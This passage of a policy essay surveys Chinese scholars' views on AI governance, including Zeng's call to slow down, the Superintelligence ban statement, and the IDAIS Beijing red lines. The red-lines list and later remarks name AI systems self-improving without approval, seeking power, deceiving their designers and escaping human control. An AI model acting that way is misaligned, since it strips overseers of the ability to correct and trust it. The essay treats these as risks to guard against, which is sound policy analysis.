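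Zeng's proposal also differs from Amodei's. He says countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development, and he wants an effective international institution to coordinate the rules. He doesn't try to preserve any country's lead. This may explain why China Daily printed his argument in February and attacked Amodei's in September, although the newspaper noted that Zeng's views were not necessarily its own.

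Zeng had expressed similar concerns before the interview. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that he had signed an earlier call to pause giant AI experiments and had told the United Nations Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding Chinese allies. Zeng is also comfortable with official policy. In *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (July 2026), he praised the way China coordinates development and security and welcomed the 29 countries that had just agreed to found Beijing's World AI Cooperation Organization.

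Some Chinese scholars urge less haste for a different reason. Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University, complained that people exaggerate isolated successes of AI and promise too much, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*. Officials have similarly warned against "disorderly competition and blind expansion" under AI Plus. These concerns could persuade the state to spend more slowly. But someone who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to fear recursive self-improvement, so Mei's complaint does not support Zeng's.

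### A proposed ban on superintelligence

Some Chinese scientists have asked for more than a slowdown. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Nearly 65,000 people had signed by the time the institute published its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* that month.

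The signers included Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, in Asia Business Daily, reported that Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, also signed. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible, so Yao and Zhang asked for a stricter rule than he does, though only for superintelligence.

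The newsletter also lists a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives who signed, without naming his company. Zhipu's chief executive is Zhang Peng (Peng Zhang in Western order), but the name is common and this may be another man. If they are the same person, he signed nine months before Zhipu's founder announced a plan to reach the sum of human intelligence. That would not necessarily make him a hypocrite, since a person may want a ban that binds everybody and still compete while there is none, much as Liu Shengyu joined an arms race he called cruel.

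### The Beijing red lines

Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on more precise limits in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Yao and Zhang Yaqin started in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading Western AI researchers. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants drew up five red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

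1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
2. take actions to increase its power and influence unduly;
3. substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties against biological and chemical weapons;
4. carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other lines.

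The rule on self-improvement also covers an AI system that creates new systems of similar or greater ability. Because the rule requires human assistance as well as approval, a person could not approve the process and then leave the system to redesign itself. Zhipu could still use models to write training data under supervision, but the last step of Tang's self-training plan would be hard to reconcile with the rule. Yao signed the statement, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

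The scientists also wanted governments to register large training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross a red line. At the next meeting, in Venice, the participants extended this duty to systems still in development. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to convince their own country's authorities.

This answers Xue's warning better than a rule that applies only after a violation. If a company cannot know whether its next model will cross a line, it cannot show that the model won't, so it has to wait until it has better evidence. Nobody can prove much about a model that does not exist yet. Regulators would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and a strict regulator could stop frontier training altogether. These rules could therefore lead to a long pause, even though the Beijing scientists did not explicitly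 ask for one.

The newest IDAIS declaration concentrates on nearer dangers. At a meeting in London in 2026, Yao, Zhang and others warned that within a year, groups with very little technical skill would be able to use some cyberattack methods that only states have now. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve testing, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). These demands are easier to reconcile with "development is paramount" than the red line on self-improvement is, but companies that publish their models' weights would struggle to meet them, since users can remove the safeguards.

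### How scholars reach the government

The scholars on both sides of this argument have access to officials. Gao's committee advises on national strategy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Xue as an outside adviser to the State Council. The State Council's research centre hosted the March forum where Xue spoke about agents. Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, said on the same panel that China must resolutely prevent AI from developing abilities that escape human control. He also wanted people to move beyond "AGI anxiety".

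Xue, Yao and Zeng are all associated with the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that advises the government and represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and MIRI reports that he called for attention to "existential risks". People with such views have an official role in China, so Beijing has probably heard the argument for strict limits.

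It is harder to show that the scholars have changed policy. In a June 2026 speech, Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, 2026). Scholars had used similar language for years, but Li could have taken it from his own officials or from the news. He also concluded that governance must keep up with the technology, which is closer to Xue's position than to Zeng's. The scholars may soon have a better opportunity to influence policy, because Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on a general AI law, the Free Press Journal reported. Such a law could require human approval for AI self-improvement.

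Political conditions affect what the scholars say in public. Before September 2026, a Chinese scientist could call for slower development as a general principle, but afterwards he would seem to be siding with an American executive who wants to keep China behind. Zeng and Yao may still hold their earlier views, and a panel that included them might have expressed different views. But Gao may have meant what he said, since many people outside China also think development should come first.

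### How far companies have followed them

Scholars reach companies partly through speeches. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), an observer's account of the July event in Shanghai, describes how officials and academics use careful language on stage that companies then interpret as policy guidance. By that logic, a founder who read Gao's remarks would conclude that the state does not expect him to slow down, but that he might get into trouble over a system that rewrites its own goals.

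Other contacts are more direct. After agreeing on the Beijing red lines, the IDAIS scientists presented them to senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI. The meeting's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that the officials were enthusiastic but records no promise from any company. Scholars also run state-backed laboratories. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI among the scientists most vocal about safety.

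The best example of a scholarly idea reaching a company comes from Zhou's laboratory, which helped write the framework of yellow and red lines that Zhipu and Concordia AI adapted for open models in November. However, Zhipu has not announced that it will stop a training run if a model crosses one of the lines.

Zhipu is also the company most likely to listen, because it came out of Tsinghua, where Tang is a professor and Yao, Xue and Zhang Yaqin work. Tang may even have met the Beijing scientists' request that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. He promised ten billion for interpretability, which, if he meant yuan, equals about half of what Zhipu set aside in September for new models, self-training and computing power. But he wants to remove the human involvement in self-improvement that the scientists wanted to make compulsory. No leading Chinese company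 has publicly adopted their rule on self-improvement or endorsed Zeng's call to slow down.
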